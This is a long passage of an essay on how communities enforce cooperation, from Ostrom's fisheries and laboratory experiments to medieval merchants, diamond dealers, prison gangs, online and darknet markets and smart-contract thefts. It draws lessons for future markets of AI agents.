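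### Communities that failed

Bodrum, another Turkish port, had a successful fishery until the 1970s. The government then encouraged some fishers to build trawlers and rarely enforced the law that required trawlers to stay at least three miles offshore. More boats followed, and by 1983 about 400 fishers were working the area, in six groups with different equipment and interests. The cooperative that had tried to mediate between them had disappeared. The total catch stayed about the same, but each boat caught much less for its effort and the fleet ran at a loss.

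The fishers of Mawelle in Sri Lanka did much better at sharing, but still failed because nothing limited the number of nets. They caught anchovies with half-mile nets hauled in from a beach that had room for two at a time. An elaborate rotation gave every net a turn at the best place and hour, and an anthropologist who spent two years there saw no dispute over the order. Twenty or thirty nets would have been enough, but the village came to own 100, and in 1971 the average net was used only seven times. A 1933 national law was supposed to cap the number at 32, but when some fishers asked officials to enforce it, others persuaded the officials not to.

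Ostrom scored fourteen cases, some of them groups of similar communities, against the eight principles. The six she judged robust met every principle that applied to them, while the five failures met at most three. She called the three cases in between fragile. Alanya was one of these because it had no limit on newcomers, like Mawelle, but had not yet attracted too many.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. Ostrom chose the oldest communities because they had lasted and then drew the principles from them, so their perfect scores don't count as a test of those principles. The failures are a fairer test, but there are few of them and she knew the outcomes when she scored them. The most persuasive comparison is of three groundwater basins under Los Angeles, which she lists twice. The pumpers met two of the principles while they were draining the basins, and all eight after they negotiated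 limits, partly through lawsuits. The new arrangements had already lasted 30 to 40 years when she wrote.

Ostrom's 2009 Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, cited later and much larger studies of forests around the world and of irrigation in Nepal. She said that they challenge the presumption that governments always protect resources better than users do. This claim is modest, since a few well-run village forests are enough to refute "always". The Nobel Prize organisation's summary of her work, *Popular information*, makes the stronger claim that monitoring and enforcement work better when insiders do them.

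### Talk and fines in the laboratory

Field cases differ in too many ways to show how much penalties contribute. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, used experiments to separate the effects of penalties from those of promises. Some groups could talk but not punish, some could punish but not talk, and some could do both. Ostrom (2002), in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, describes the design and gives results for the wider series of experiments, drawing on the three researchers' 1994 book.

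Eight people each received 10 or 25 tokens a round. They could put them into a safe investment with a fixed return or into a shared resource, whose return per token fell as the group put in more. The group did best with 36 tokens in the resource. The figures Ostrom gives imply a simple formula. If one player puts in *x* tokens and the whole group puts in *X*, the player's gain over the safe investment is proportional to

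*x*(72 − *X*).

The group's total gain, *X*(72 − *X*), is largest at *X* = 36, where it equals 1,296. A self-interested player ignores the losses their tokens cause the other seven and adds tokens until *x* = 72 − *X*. If all eight do this, each puts in 8 tokens, for a total of 64, and the group gains 512, a little under 40% of the maximum.

In the rounds with fines, each player could see what every other player had invested and could pay a fee to have someone fined. Players knew each other only by computer number. The percentages below are shares of the maximum gain.

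| Condition | Tokens each | Gain from the resource | After fees and fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| No talk, no fines | 10 | 34% | |
| Talk before every round | 10 | 99% | |
| No talk, no fines | 25 | 21% | |
| Talk once | 25 | 55% | |
| Talk before every round | 25 | 73% | |
| Fines, no talk | 25 | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once, fines imposed by the experimenters | 25 | 85% | 67% |
| Talk, then a vote in favour of fines | 25 | 93% | 90% |

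Talking helped a great deal, even though promises weren't binding. It helped players find the best plan, reach agreements and come to trust each other, and it let them scold the group when somebody cheated. Knowing the plan wasn't enough by itself, since in another experiment that Ostrom cites, the researcher told players the best joint strategy and they behaved better for only one round. Promises were less reliable when each player had 25 tokens. Eight such players hold 200 tokens, far more than the 72 at which the resource stops being worth using, so a few defectors can do much more harm.

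When players could fine each other but not talk, the group ended up worse off than with no fines, getting 9% of the possible gain instead of 21%. Players fined those who took too much, but they also seem to have fined people they suspected of fining them. Fines worked far better once the group had agreed on what counted as taking too much. This fits Hadfield and Weingast's argument that punishers need a shared definition of wrongdoing.

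The groups that voted for fines came close to the maximum, and their members broke only 4% of their agreements. Comparing them with groups that had fines imposed may somewhat overstate the benefit of voting, because groups that choose to punish cheats may have been more cooperative to begin with. But a later experiment, *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, used a different shared resource and found that letting players punish each other raised neither cooperation nor yield, whether or not they could talk. Agreements worked significantly better. The evidence that talking helps is therefore stronger than the evidence that individual fines do.

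In these experiments, each player decided whom to punish and paid to do it, which researchers call peer punishment. Törbel and Valencia mostly used something closer to pool punishment, in which members support a common enforcer. That enforcer can check the facts, apply one standard and stop feuds, which eight people fining each other in silence cannot do. But in a model of irrigation by Ostrom and Franz Weissing, the risk of being caught limits water theft only if guards gain enough from catching thieves to make watching worthwhile.

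Even in the laboratory, peer punishment had outside help. The computers showed every investment free of charge, and the experimenters deducted the fines, so nobody could hide a breach or refuse to pay. A market that copied this arrangement would need someone to reveal breaches and collect fines. It would also need traders who respond to promises and scolding as people do. Whether AI agents do is a question for experiments on the models themselves.

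### Enforcement of their own making

The Valencia water court satisfies all three criteria for a standing enforcement institution. It meets every week whether or not anyone has a dispute, any syndic with an interest in the case steps aside, and it can impose fines. Castellón's arrangement was also permanent and could punish, but it fits less well because the syndic received two-thirds of each fine and so gained from finding people guilty. Alanya, one of the cases Ostrom called fragile, comes closest to being a successful commons without an enforcer. The fishers there defend their own turns and settle the occasional breach in the coffeehouse.

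Ostrom argued that these communities needed enforcement. If reputation and shared norms alone could have kept cooperation stable in the long run, she reasoned, the communities would not have spent so much on guards and penalties. The inference isn't certain, since a village may keep a guard out of habit, but it is hard to believe that so many poor farming communities spent centuries paying for something useless.

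Most of the successful communities relied partly on the state, mixing public and private arrangements. Groundwater pumpers in Los Angeles used the courts to settle who could take how much, and Alanya's fishers had the backing of national law. In Mawelle, the fishery failed partly because the state refused to enforce the cap on nets.

A village guard in Ostrom's cases was very different from Hardin's all-powerful state. The farmers paid the guard and could dismiss him. Fines were often trivial, a hearing took part of a morning, and no outside authority did the daily work of enforcement. This undermines the case for handing every shared resource to a government, but it doesn't show that users can do without a body that judges and punishes. For the forecast about agent economies, the successful cases favour a standing enforcer run by the users, with some outside help, over no standing enforcer.

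The failures also show how badly a community needs a standing enforcement institution. Bodrum's fishers needed one in the weak sense, because they went on catching about as many fish as before, but at a much higher cost. The need was closer to the strong sense in the Los Angeles basins, because continued pumping would have let in seawater and could have destroyed them for good.

### Which principles could AI agents meet?

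The communities Ostrom studied were small and settled by the standards of the internet. The largest had about 15,000 users, each lay within one country, and most people expected their children to farm the same land. Ostrom accepted that Hardin's model predicts well when users act independently, do not trust or talk to each other and care little about the future. Her examples were the collapses of the Pacific sardine and Antarctic blue whale fisheries. AI agents can at least talk to each other easily. But in an open population, where anyone can add an agent at any time, there is little reason to expect trust or a long shared future.

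| Principle | Open population of AI agents | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Breaks it | Anyone can join, and one principal can run thousands of agents |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Could meet it by design | Software can adjust limits minute by minute as demand changes |
| A say in the rules | Could meet it by design | Voting is cheap, but false identities can swing a vote unless each principal has a fixed share |
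| Monitoring | Meets it in part | A shared service can log every request, but a false or outdated file is hard to spot |
| Graduated sanctions | Breaks it while new names are free | A repeat offender can come back as a first offender |
| Quick, cheap dispute settlement | Could meet it by design | An automated judge could rule in seconds if both sides trust it and its evidence |
| Recognition by the state | Depends on governments | Principals need legal room to set joint rules, and competition law may forbid some of them |
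| Nested layers | Could meet it by design | A marketplace's rules can operate within those of a payment network and a country |

Boundaries come first because several of the other principles fail without them. Suppose the operator of a hotel-booking site limits each agent to 100 requests an hour to prevent overload. A firm that wants 10,000 requests can simply run 100 agents. The Japanese villages had faced the same problem with large families, and their solution carries over well. The operator could give the allowance, and votes on the rules, to each principal, however many agents it runs. But villages already knew their households, whereas someone would have to check which agents belong to which principal. With that check, the population is no longer fully open, but without it, the population is in the same position as Mawelle, where a fair rotation did not stop the number of nets from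 growing.

Graduated sanctions would also fail, though less obviously. A fine of a few pennies was enough in Castellón partly because the thief would need water again in two weeks, from neighbours who knew what he had done. An agent that can change its name for free would only ever face the penalty for a first offence, however often it cheated. A large deposit would make cheats pay more, but confiscating it for a minor breach is the sort of harsh penalty Ostrom's communities avoided. A farmer caught stealing also lost face in the village, whereas an agent's principal may never hear about a breach unless it costs money.

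Monitoring looks more promising, at least for shared resources. A booking site could copy Alanya and sell timed slots, so that an agent whose slot was already in use would notice at once and have a reason to complain. This would help little with a private sale, such as that of the hotel prices, where only the buyer sees the file.

Agents might also work out good rules much faster than people did. Alanya's fishers needed a decade, while software could try hundreds of variations in a week. But Ostrom also warned that outside changes can come too fast for a community to adapt its institutions. The fishers were learning about a stretch of sea that stayed much the same from year to year, whereas agents would be learning about each other. A rule that restrains this year's models may not restrain their replacements.

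## What happened when trading communities outgrew mutual trust?

Ostrom's villagers lived beside the resource they shared and could watch each other use it. Merchants have a harder time because they deal in private, often at a distance, and with people who may never come back. Seven communities, from medieval merchants to users of an illegal drug site, show how people coped when they had to trade with strangers. We can compare them by how many people traded, how quickly they came and went, how much a cheat could gain, how hard it was to start again under a new name, and what enforcement arose.

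### Merchants who wrote to each other

The Maghribis were Jewish merchants, mostly of North African origin, who traded around the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. A merchant in Egypt who shipped pepper to Sicily needed an agent there to sell it, and the agent could report a false price or keep the money. Greif (1989), in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, used letters preserved in a Cairo synagogue to argue that the merchants kept agents honest by forming a "coalition" whose members would not hire an agent who had cheated any of them.

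Greif (2012) argues in *The Maghribi traders* that even a merchant who had lost nothing would join the boycott, because a known cheat is a bad agent to hire. If everyone expects that nobody will employ the cheat again, he has no future business to protect and will probably cheat his next employer too, so it is in each merchant's own interest not to hire him. This avoids the second-order free-rider problem, but only if the merchants share that expectation and hear who has cheated. The Maghribis did pass on such news, since about 15% of the content of their letters was about other traders' behaviour.

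Other traders accused Abūn ben Sadaqa of Jerusalem of embezzling a Maghribi elder's money, and he complained that a former associate was ashamed to receive his letters. A Tunisian agent accused of keeping the proceeds of a sale wrote that his debtors were conspiring not to pay him. Traders could impose this second penalty because they usually held some of an agent's own money, since 71% of regular Maghribi traders acted as both merchants and agents, compared with 21% in Genoa.

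In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, Edwards and Ogilvie reject this account, arguing that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed and that the Maghribis used the courts to enforce agreements with agents. Greif replies that their references contain at most four lawsuits between Maghribis over agency, while the papers of two leading merchants alone mention more than 550 associates. In one of the four lawsuits, the plaintiff had waited about ten years for his partner's accounts.

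The small number of lawsuits is weaker evidence than it seems. As Greif points out, a court may hear few cases because it deters cheating or because nobody uses it. The two sides also disagree less than their tone suggests. Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some of the traders formed a web of trusted associates, which helped with enforcement. Greif accepts that courts publicised cheating and helped define it, much like the body that classifies conduct in Hadfield and Weingast's model. The Maghribis are therefore fair evidence that loss of reputation can be the main punishment for cheating among several hundred merchants, but poor evidence that this can work without any court.

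Greif contrasts the Maghribis with the merchants of twelfth-century Genoa, who relied more on courts and left tens of thousands of notarised contracts with agents. He attributes the difference to culture, describing the Maghribis as more collectivist and the Genoese as more individualist. But Genoa's trade was also more open. Of 1,363 people recorded in its long-distance trade between 1190 and 1192, a third were foreigners or came from nearby towns. Merchants who deal with that many outsiders have reason to want a court, whatever their culture.

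### Who judged at the Champagne fairs?

The fairs of Champagne, in what is now north-eastern France, were the centre of European trade for much of the thirteenth century. Six fairs a year, each lasting about six weeks, rotated among four towns. Flemish and French merchants brought cloth, and Italians and Provençals brought spices and luxuries. A buyer who found a fault in the goods after the fair might never see the seller again.

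Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) argue in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* that a boycott could still have worked among so many traders if somebody kept records. In their model, a trader pays a judge before each deal to learn whether the other party has an unpaid judgment against him. If the deal goes wrong, the victim can ask the judge for damages. If the cheat refuses to pay them, the judge records this, and the next trader who asks will know to punish him. Only traders who enquired before a deal can bring a dispute over it to the judge, so each has a selfish reason to enquire and pay the fee. The judge needs no police, and traders don't have to keep track of the reputations of thousands of merchants.

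The scheme works only if enquiries, evidence and hearings are cheap enough, given how profitable and frequent trade is. For agents selling data at a tenth of a cent, each enquiry would have to cost a small fraction of that. Milgrom and colleagues also consider a judge who demands bribes by threatening to damage honest traders' reputations, and find that the scheme can survive some of these threats.

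The model was meant to show how merchants could manage without a state, but its history looks wrong on that point. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011) found in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?* that the counts of Champagne ran four levels of public courts. From the 1170s the counts also appointed fair-wardens, who held court throughout each fair by the 1220s at the latest. By the 1260s the wardens could confiscate goods and fine or imprison merchants. Foreign merchants could also choose town courts and, at certain times, church courts, so the courts competed for their cases. One priory's court was so busy that it usually sat until midnight on the last day of its annual week.

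Still, the public authorities used the kind of penalty in the model. They couldn't arrest people in Italy, but they could shut them out of a market that merchants wanted to attend. When men from Piacenza kidnapped and robbed merchants on their way to the fairs in 1242–3, the count threatened to ban all Piacenzan merchants unless the victims received compensation. Exclusion could apparently work at a distance, as Milgrom and colleagues argued, though they seem to have been wrong about who imposed it.

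The same model has become linked to the larger claim that medieval merchants created and shared a single body of commercial law, the "law merchant". Kadens argues in *The Medieval Law Merchant* that no such law existed. The phrase first appears in late thirteenth-century England, where it referred mostly to special court procedures. In *Order within Law, Variety within Custom*, Kadens (2004) adds that merchants' customs depended on public police power and might not have worked without it. Dyble (2025) reports in *The Twentieth-Century Origins of the Medieval Lex Mercatoria Thesis* that archival research has so far found virtually no evidence of a universal customary law. The model requires a trusted record, not a universal law, so this criticism matters less for it than for the many people who cite the Middle Ages as proof that trade can govern itself.

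Public enforcement carried its own risk, because merchants could take their business elsewhere if they stopped trusting the authorities to be fair. The French crown took over Champagne in 1285 with no immediate damage to its fairs. Tax revenue from five of them peaked at about 8,400 livres in 1296, then fell to about 3,300 within three years. Ogilvie's *Medieval Champagne Fairs* attributes the fairs' success to rulers who served all merchants alike and their decline to rulers who favoured privileged groups.

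### Diamond dealers and the limits of gossip

New York's diamond dealers had good public courts nearby but avoided them. *Opting Out of the Legal System* (Bernstein, 1992) describes the Diamond Dealers Club, whose 2,000 members could make a binding deal with a handshake and a few customary words. Dealers often sold stones on 30 or 60 days' credit, so a dishonest buyer had time to disappear without paying.

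The club made new identities hard to obtain. An applicant needed two years in the trade and had to let the club display his photograph for ten days so that members could object. New members paid $5,000 and spent two years on probation. They also had to bring any dispute with another member to the club's arbitrators, and the club could fine or expel anyone who went to court instead.

Members of the diamond exchange filed about 150 complaints a year, of which 30 to 40 reached a judgment. The arbitrators, elected by the membership, kept the result secret if the loser paid promptly. If he didn't pay within ten working days, the exchange displayed his name and photograph and reported him to every other diamond exchange in a worldwide federation of twenty. Because of this secrecy, even a dealer who had already cheated still had a reputation to protect by paying. The arbitrators could also impose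 penalties well beyond compensation. After one dealer falsely accused another of stealing a stone, they ordered the accuser to apologise publicly and give $50,000 to charity.

New York's diamond dealers ran a standing enforcement institution that relied mainly on reputation. Courts outside the trade supported it. State courts upheld the agreement to arbitrate and could confirm an award, and rabbinical courts could ban an Orthodox dealer from the religious community. *How Community Institutions Create Economic Advantage* (Richman, 2006) attributes much of the system's success to family and community ties, including the businesses that dealers hoped to hand down to their children. A software agent has no family, and a firm that recently set one up may not belong to such a community either.

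Bernstein found that as the trade opened up, younger dealers, who knew their partners less well, often put the main terms of their deals in writing, although the rules didn't require it. The industry was moving from close-knit groups towards a system in which technology spread news of dealers' reputations between markets.

Even this close community didn't rely on reputation alone. A broker might tell a seller that the buyer had offered $400 a carat when the offer was $500, and keep the difference. Gossip would rarely expose him, so the buyer wrote the offer on an envelope containing the stone and signed across the seal.

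Kadens (2019), in *Cheating Pays*, argues that reputation is generally weak against small frauds of this kind because victims often fail to notice them. The paper's example is a seventeenth-century London grocer who cheated extensively and stayed in business even after the authorities caught and publicly punished him. Kadens (2015) found many other premodern cheats who went on trading with great success.

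This qualifies Fudenberg and Wolitzky's conclusion that community enforcement suits low-stakes trade. It may suit cheap deals in which failure is obvious, such as when a file never arrives. A seller who puts outdated prices in one file in ten is more like the grocer, because buyers may not notice the problem.

### Prisoners, gangs and debts

Prisoners trade drugs, food and favours on credit, and no court will enforce the debts. David Skarbek's *The Social Order of the Underworld* (2014) examines why gangs came to govern much of this trade in California, where prisons had operated without gangs for more than a century.

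Before the gangs, prisoners relied on an informal "convict code" that required them to pay their debts and never inform on each other. A man who broke it lost standing and might be shunned or beaten. The code worked only if prisoners knew who had broken it, which became harder as their numbers rose. California held about 11,000 prisoners in 1950 and more than 20,000 in 1960, and many of the newcomers were young and knew nobody inside. The Mexican Mafia, usually counted as the state's first prison gang, formed in 1957. The population reached about 24,500 in 1980 and passed 160,000 by 2000, while gangs spread through the men's prisons.

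Gangs made it possible to lend to a stranger. If a member failed to pay a drug debt to someone in another gang, his own gang could pay it, make him work it off, or beat him. The lender only needed to know which gang the borrower belonged to. Skarbek compares this with the "community responsibility system" that Greif described in medieval Europe, where a town could seize the goods of any merchant from a defaulter's home town. Both arrangements gave the group a reason to control its members.

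Prison gangs kept order partly because riots and lockdowns were bad for the drug trade. They pass two of the three tests for a standing enforcement institution, since they were permanent and could punish. They fail the third because they profited from the trade they governed and had reason to side with their own members. An agent economy could end up with something similar if a few large companies vouched for their own agents and settled disputes among themselves, leaving outside agents with little protection.

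The prison case has an advantage over the others because the prison population grew for reasons unrelated to trade. Courts and legislatures sent more people to prison, whereas a market may grow because it has good enforcement. Skarbek also points to California's women's prisons, which held far fewer people and continued to rely on informal norms. But size isn't the only possible cause of prison gangs. Racial conflict and the arrival of street-gang members also encouraged them, and the Mexican Mafia formed before most of the population growth.

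### Strangers online

eBay began in 1995 as a site where strangers auctioned goods to each other, and early the next year it introduced public feedback. Buyers and sellers could rate each other after a sale, and everyone could read the ratings. This was close to a pure reputation system, but the ratings were suspiciously kind. In *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions* (2002), Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser found that buyers in 1999 commented on about half of their purchases and made negative comments less than 1% of the time. Some unhappy buyers kept quiet because the seller could retaliate with a bad rating, until eBay took that power away from sellers in 2008.

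Sellers could also escape a bad reputation fairly easily by starting again under a new name. Resnick, Zeckhauser and two colleagues later had an established seller offer matched batches of old postcards under its own name and under new ones. Buyers paid about 8% more when the seller used its established name, so a cheat who started again would have to accept modestly lower prices.

eBay's feedback system soon needed to be supplemented with ways to resolve disputes. In a 1999 pilot, researchers from the University of Massachusetts mediated about 200 eBay disputes by email. SquareTrade then offered free negotiation software, with a human mediator available for a fee. Neither service could force a seller to pay. Around 2010 eBay introduced a guarantee under which its own staff and software could decide a claim, refund the buyer and recover the money from the seller. This was a standing enforcement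 institution, funded largely by sellers' fees. Colin Rule, who ran dispute resolution for eBay and its payments company PayPal until 2011, said there were 60 million disputes a year and that software resolved about 90% of them without staff.

eBay may have relied on the courts behind it. Darknet markets, which sell mostly illegal drugs through software that hides users' identities, are a useful check because their traders can't sue anyone. Silk Road, the first large one, opened in 2011. It used feedback, held buyers' money in escrow, and had an administrator rule on disputes. In *Traveling the Silk Road* (2013), Nicolas Christin estimated that sales in 2012 were about $1.2 million a month, of which the operators took about $92,000 in commission. Most sellers disappeared within about three months of arriving.

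The traders had recreated a private enforcer in a market with no legal protection, but no higher authority oversaw that enforcer. In March 2015 the administrators of Evolution, by then one of the largest darknet markets, shut the site and vanished with about $12 million of users' money. Other markets ended the same way. An administrator gains more by stealing the money in escrow once it exceeds the commission he expects to earn in future. These thefts made the trade costlier but didn't end it, because buyers moved to other markets.

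### What the cases suggest about size and turnover

| Community | Size | Turnover | Value at stake | Cost of a new identity | Enforcement that arose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maghribis, 11th century | Several hundred or more | Low | Cargoes in agents' hands | High: other traders knew a man's family and birthplace | Boycotts; the role of courts is disputed |
| Genoa, 1190–92 | 1,363 people on record | Probably higher, with a third outsiders | Capital sent abroad with agents | Unclear | Courts and notarised contracts |
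| Champagne fairs, 13th century | Merchants from much of western Europe | High, with six fairs a year | Bulk cloth and spices, large loans | Fairly high: the authorities could ban a whole town | Public courts and fair-wardens |
| New York diamond club, about 1990 | 2,000 members | Low | Stones sold on credit | High: $5,000 and years of good conduct | Members' own arbitrators |
| California prisons, 1950–2000 | 11,000, rising above 160,000 | High | Drug debts and personal safety | High, but strangers' pasts were hard to check | Gangs that answered for their members |
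| eBay, about 2010 | Over 90 million active users | High | Mostly small purchases | Low: a new account and lower prices at first | Rulings and refunds by the platform |
| Silk Road, 2012 | A few hundred sellers | Very high | Drug parcels | Low for buyers, higher for sellers, who bought their accounts | Escrow and rulings by administrators |

Turnover looks more important than size. The diamond club had more members than Silk Road had sellers, but it could punish a dealer after he defaulted by displaying his photograph, because dealers usually wanted to stay in the trade. Silk Road had to hold buyers' money in advance because most of its sellers would soon be gone. Agents with disposable names are much more like Silk Road's sellers than like the diamond dealers, even in a market with only a few hundred agents.

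Reputation still mattered as trading communities grew. The count of Champagne, the diamond club and eBay all punished cheats partly by damaging their access to future trade. But now somebody kept the record, judged disputed cases and decided who could trade again.

Some traders avoided the problem by exchanging goods and money on the spot. Bernstein notes that this lets diamond dealers trade with people whose reputations they hardly know. Classified-ad sites such as Craigslist, where strangers meet and pay in cash, have grown very large with little dispute resolution. The data seller in the hotel example would not need an enforcer either if the buyer could check the file and pay for it at the same time.

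These seven cases are weak statistical evidence. Scholars wrote about them because something remarkable happened, and a community that stopped trading when trust ran out would have left few records. The cases also aren't independent, since Silk Road partly copied its design from eBay's feedback system. Some of the most important facts are disputed too. Champagne is a case of private enforcement if Milgrom and colleagues are right, but of public enforcement if Edwards and Ogilvie are. Anyone using the cases as base rates would have to settle that dispute first.

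The order of events also makes it harder to conclude that growth created the need for enforcement. The counts of Champagne had appointed fair-wardens by 1174, and historians usually date the fairs' dominance from about 1180. Silk Road offered escrow before it was large. In both cases, the enforcer may have attracted the strangers. If so, an agent economy without enforcement might never grow large enough for the lack of it to cause a crisis. Agents would deal mainly with partners their principals already knew.

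## Can smart contracts take the place of an enforcer?

Diamond dealers who swap a stone for cash on the spot need no arbitrator, and a smart contract can arrange a similar swap between agents that have never dealt with each other. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds assets and transfers them when coded conditions are met. Once it holds money, neither party can withdraw it except as the program allows. This is most useful against agents with names they can easily discard, because a seller that plans to disappear cannot take the deposit before the program releases it.

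### A dataset in escrow

Suppose the travel agency's agent wants a year of hotel prices, which the data company sells for $500. The seller's agent encrypts the file and sends it, so the buyer can't read it yet. The agents then put a short program on a blockchain. It contains the price, both parties' addresses, a deadline and a hash of the decryption key. A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from the key, but nobody can work out the key from the hash.

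1. The buyer's agent signs a transaction that moves $500 from its wallet to the contract.
2. The seller's agent checks on the public ledger that the money is there.
3. The seller's agent submits the key. The program computes its hash and, if this matches the stored one, pays the seller. The key is now on the public ledger, where the buyer's agent reads it and opens the file.
4. If no matching key arrives by the deadline, the buyer's agent can reclaim the $500.

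The payment and the key change hands together, so the seller can no longer take the money without sending the key. But the program checks only that the seller supplied the promised key, which might unlock last month's prices, random numbers or nothing at all.

Cryptography can narrow this gap. In 2016 the programmer Gregory Maxwell bought the solution to a sudoku puzzle for a tenth of a bitcoin. Before he paid, a zero-knowledge proof showed him that the encrypted solution was correct without revealing it. The method works for anything a program can test, such as whether a file has 365 rows, but no program can determine from the file alone whether a room in Lisbon cost €140 last March.

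Other release rules create other problems. If the contract waits for the buyer's approval, a buyer that has already read the file can refuse to pay. If the contract destroys the $500 whenever the buyer complains, cheating earns the seller nothing, but a dishonest buyer can demand a $100 rebate for not complaining. A common compromise gives the buyer, the seller and an arbiter one key each, and any two keys release the money. The arbiter, a person or a program, then has to judge the data only if the buyer and seller disagree.

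### Missing terms and missing facts

Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't cover every contingency, and almost all contracts are incomplete. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that it then matters who holds "residual control", the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. Economists also distinguish what the parties can observe from what they can prove to an outsider. For example, a buyer of price data may know within a day that the prices are stale but be unable to prove it.

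A court can fill a gap in a contract by asking what the parties meant. A smart contract runs as written, so control over anything it doesn't cover passes to whoever finds the gap first, or to anyone who can amend the code.

The program also has no access to facts outside the blockchain. It has to get them from a source called an oracle, and the oracle problem is that the contract can be no more reliable than this source. A common safeguard is to take the median of many independent reports, so that a liar would have to corrupt about half of them. This works well for the price of a major currency, which dozens of firms can look up. It is harder to do for the price a particular hotel charged last March, because few firms know it and somebody would have to pay others to check.

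An oracle's honesty depends on much the same calculation as a trader's. Suppose an oracle earns $1,000 a month and discounts future income at 1% a month. Its future business is then worth about $100,000. Relying on the oracle is unsafe when a single false report could earn it more than that, unless it has put up a deposit.

An enforcer detects breaches, judges them and imposes penalties. Smart contracts automate the penalties very well, but they can detect and judge a breach only if the evidence is already on the ledger.

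### The DAO

The first big test came in 2016 with The DAO, an investment fund run by smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. Its members were to vote on which projects to finance. It raised about 12 million ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth about $150 million. Under the fund's terms, if the code conflicted with a description of it in words, the code took priority.

When a member withdrew money, the contract sent the ether before reducing the member's balance. A program acting as a member could therefore withdraw repeatedly before the balance changed. On 17 June 2016 someone used this flaw to take about 3.6 million ether, worth more than $50 million.

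The DAO's rules kept the ether in a new fund for about four weeks before the attacker could spend it, which gave everyone else time to argue about what to do. In an open letter, someone claiming to be the attacker called the ether a legitimate reward under the DAO's terms. Some users who had no sympathy for the attacker still held that "code is law", and that a ledger people could rewrite after a bad outcome was no better than a bank. Others replied that the members who joined the investment fund had never agreed to the bug.

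Developers first proposed that Ethereum's miners, who then ran the network, block the attacker's transactions. They dropped this plan when researchers found that it would expose the network to cheap flooding attacks. Instead, on 20 July, most of the network adopted a "hard fork", a change to the shared rules that moved the ether to a new contract from which members could withdraw it. In an informal poll weighted by ether holdings, about 87% of the vote favoured the fork, but voters held less than 6% of all ether.

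A minority refused the change and kept running the old version, which did not reverse the theft. That version survives as a separate blockchain, Ethereum Classic. The hard fork returned the members' money, but it also showed that Ethereum's ledger was final only as long as most of the network's participants wanted it to be.

### Mango Markets and the courts

Mango Markets was a lending and trading service that ran on smart contracts. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg traded with himself to inflate the price of Mango's token, then used his inflated position as collateral to borrow about $110 million. The price really had risen, so the scheme did not require an oracle to report a false one. Eisenberg called it a "successful and legal trading strategy".

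Mango's token holders voted for a settlement in which Eisenberg returned about $67 million and kept the rest. According to Blockworks' *Mango Markets Wants Eisenberg To Pay Up*, Mango's developers later sued him for $47 million and his lawyers replied that the matter was closed, leaving a court to consider whether a vote of token holders can bind anyone.

A jury convicted Eisenberg of fraud and market manipulation in 2024. In 2025 the judge threw out the commodities convictions, because prosecutors had brought them in the wrong district, and acquitted him of wire fraud. According to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, the judge reasoned on wire fraud that Mango had no terms of service, that nothing at the trial showed its "borrow" function obliged anyone to repay, and that Eisenberg had not lied about his collateral, because the software had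 measured it for itself. In a December 2025 brief, prosecutors replied that borrowing means repaying and that Mango's user guide required interest. They added that people controlled the software and had paused it once they noticed what Eisenberg was doing.

The ruling supports "code is law" only narrowly. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that the judge considered what Mango's code allowed only when assessing conduct on Mango itself. Eisenberg had also pushed up the token's price on other platforms, and for that conduct the judge looked at the effect on the wider market.

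In November 2026 another judge acquitted two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, who had taken $25 million in about 12 seconds by exploiting a software bug. Prosecutors said they had lured automated trading programs into a trap. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* reports that the judge found the brothers had made no false statement and broken no market rules, because none prohibited what they did. She stressed that she was not ruling on whether their conduct was right.

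Other defendants have gone to prison or may do so. Shakeeb Ahmed was sentenced to three years in 2024 for taking more than $12 million from two exchanges. Prosecutors called his the first conviction for hacking a smart contract (IRS, *Former security engineer sentenced to three years in prison*, 2024). In October 2026 a jury took about two hours to convict a man of stealing $53 million from the exchange Uranium Finance (Law360, *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist*). He had argued that he did nothing malicious with the exchange's code (Law360, *No Hack Involved In Alleged $53M Crypto Heist, Judge Hears*).

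The charges explain part of the difference. Wire fraud requires a deception, whereas Ahmed pleaded guilty to computer fraud, and the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York brought a computer-fraud charge in the Uranium case. Both acquittals also depended partly on a lack of rules. A court may therefore have little to enforce when agents trade under code alone, but a page of written terms would give it rules to apply.

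Uranium had first tried to settle privately. According to The Record, after an earlier, smaller theft, the exchange let the same man keep $386,000 in return for the rest of the money and promised that he would not face prosecution. Within weeks he stole the $53 million, and the exchange closed. A private bargain with an anonymous thief does little to deter the next theft, even by the same person.

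### Who steps in after a theft?

Cetus is an exchange on the Sui blockchain. The validators who run Sui put up a deposit, called a stake, for the right to check transactions and add them to the ledger. On 22 May 2025 an attacker took $223 million from Cetus. The thief was slow to convert the money, and the validators froze most of it (Jakobson, *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users*). A week later, validators with more than 90% of the stake voted to recover $162 million.

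Sui published a proposal to change the network's software so that it would move the frozen money to a new wallet without the thief's signature. Cetus, its security auditor and the Sui Foundation would jointly control the wallet and hold the money in trust for the victims, according to CryptoSlate's *Sui community approves release of $162M in tokens frozen during Cetus hack*. Ordinary holders of Sui's currency had a say only by assigning their stake to a validator who shared their view. The process took about a week, much faster than a court would be, but the people deciding had businesses that depended on Sui's reputation.

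A similar reversal followed a theft from the exchange Balancer in November 2025. DL News reports that Gnosis Chain, one of the blockchains affected, adopted a hard fork to recover $9 million. But Ethereum's users rejected a proposal to undo an earlier loss. In 2017 a user accidentally destroyed code that hundreds of digital wallets made by the company Parity depended on, locking up about $150 million in ether. The ether is still inaccessible.

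| Case | Sum involved | Who stepped in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The DAO, 2016 | More than $50 million | Ethereum's developers and miners | Members repaid, network split |
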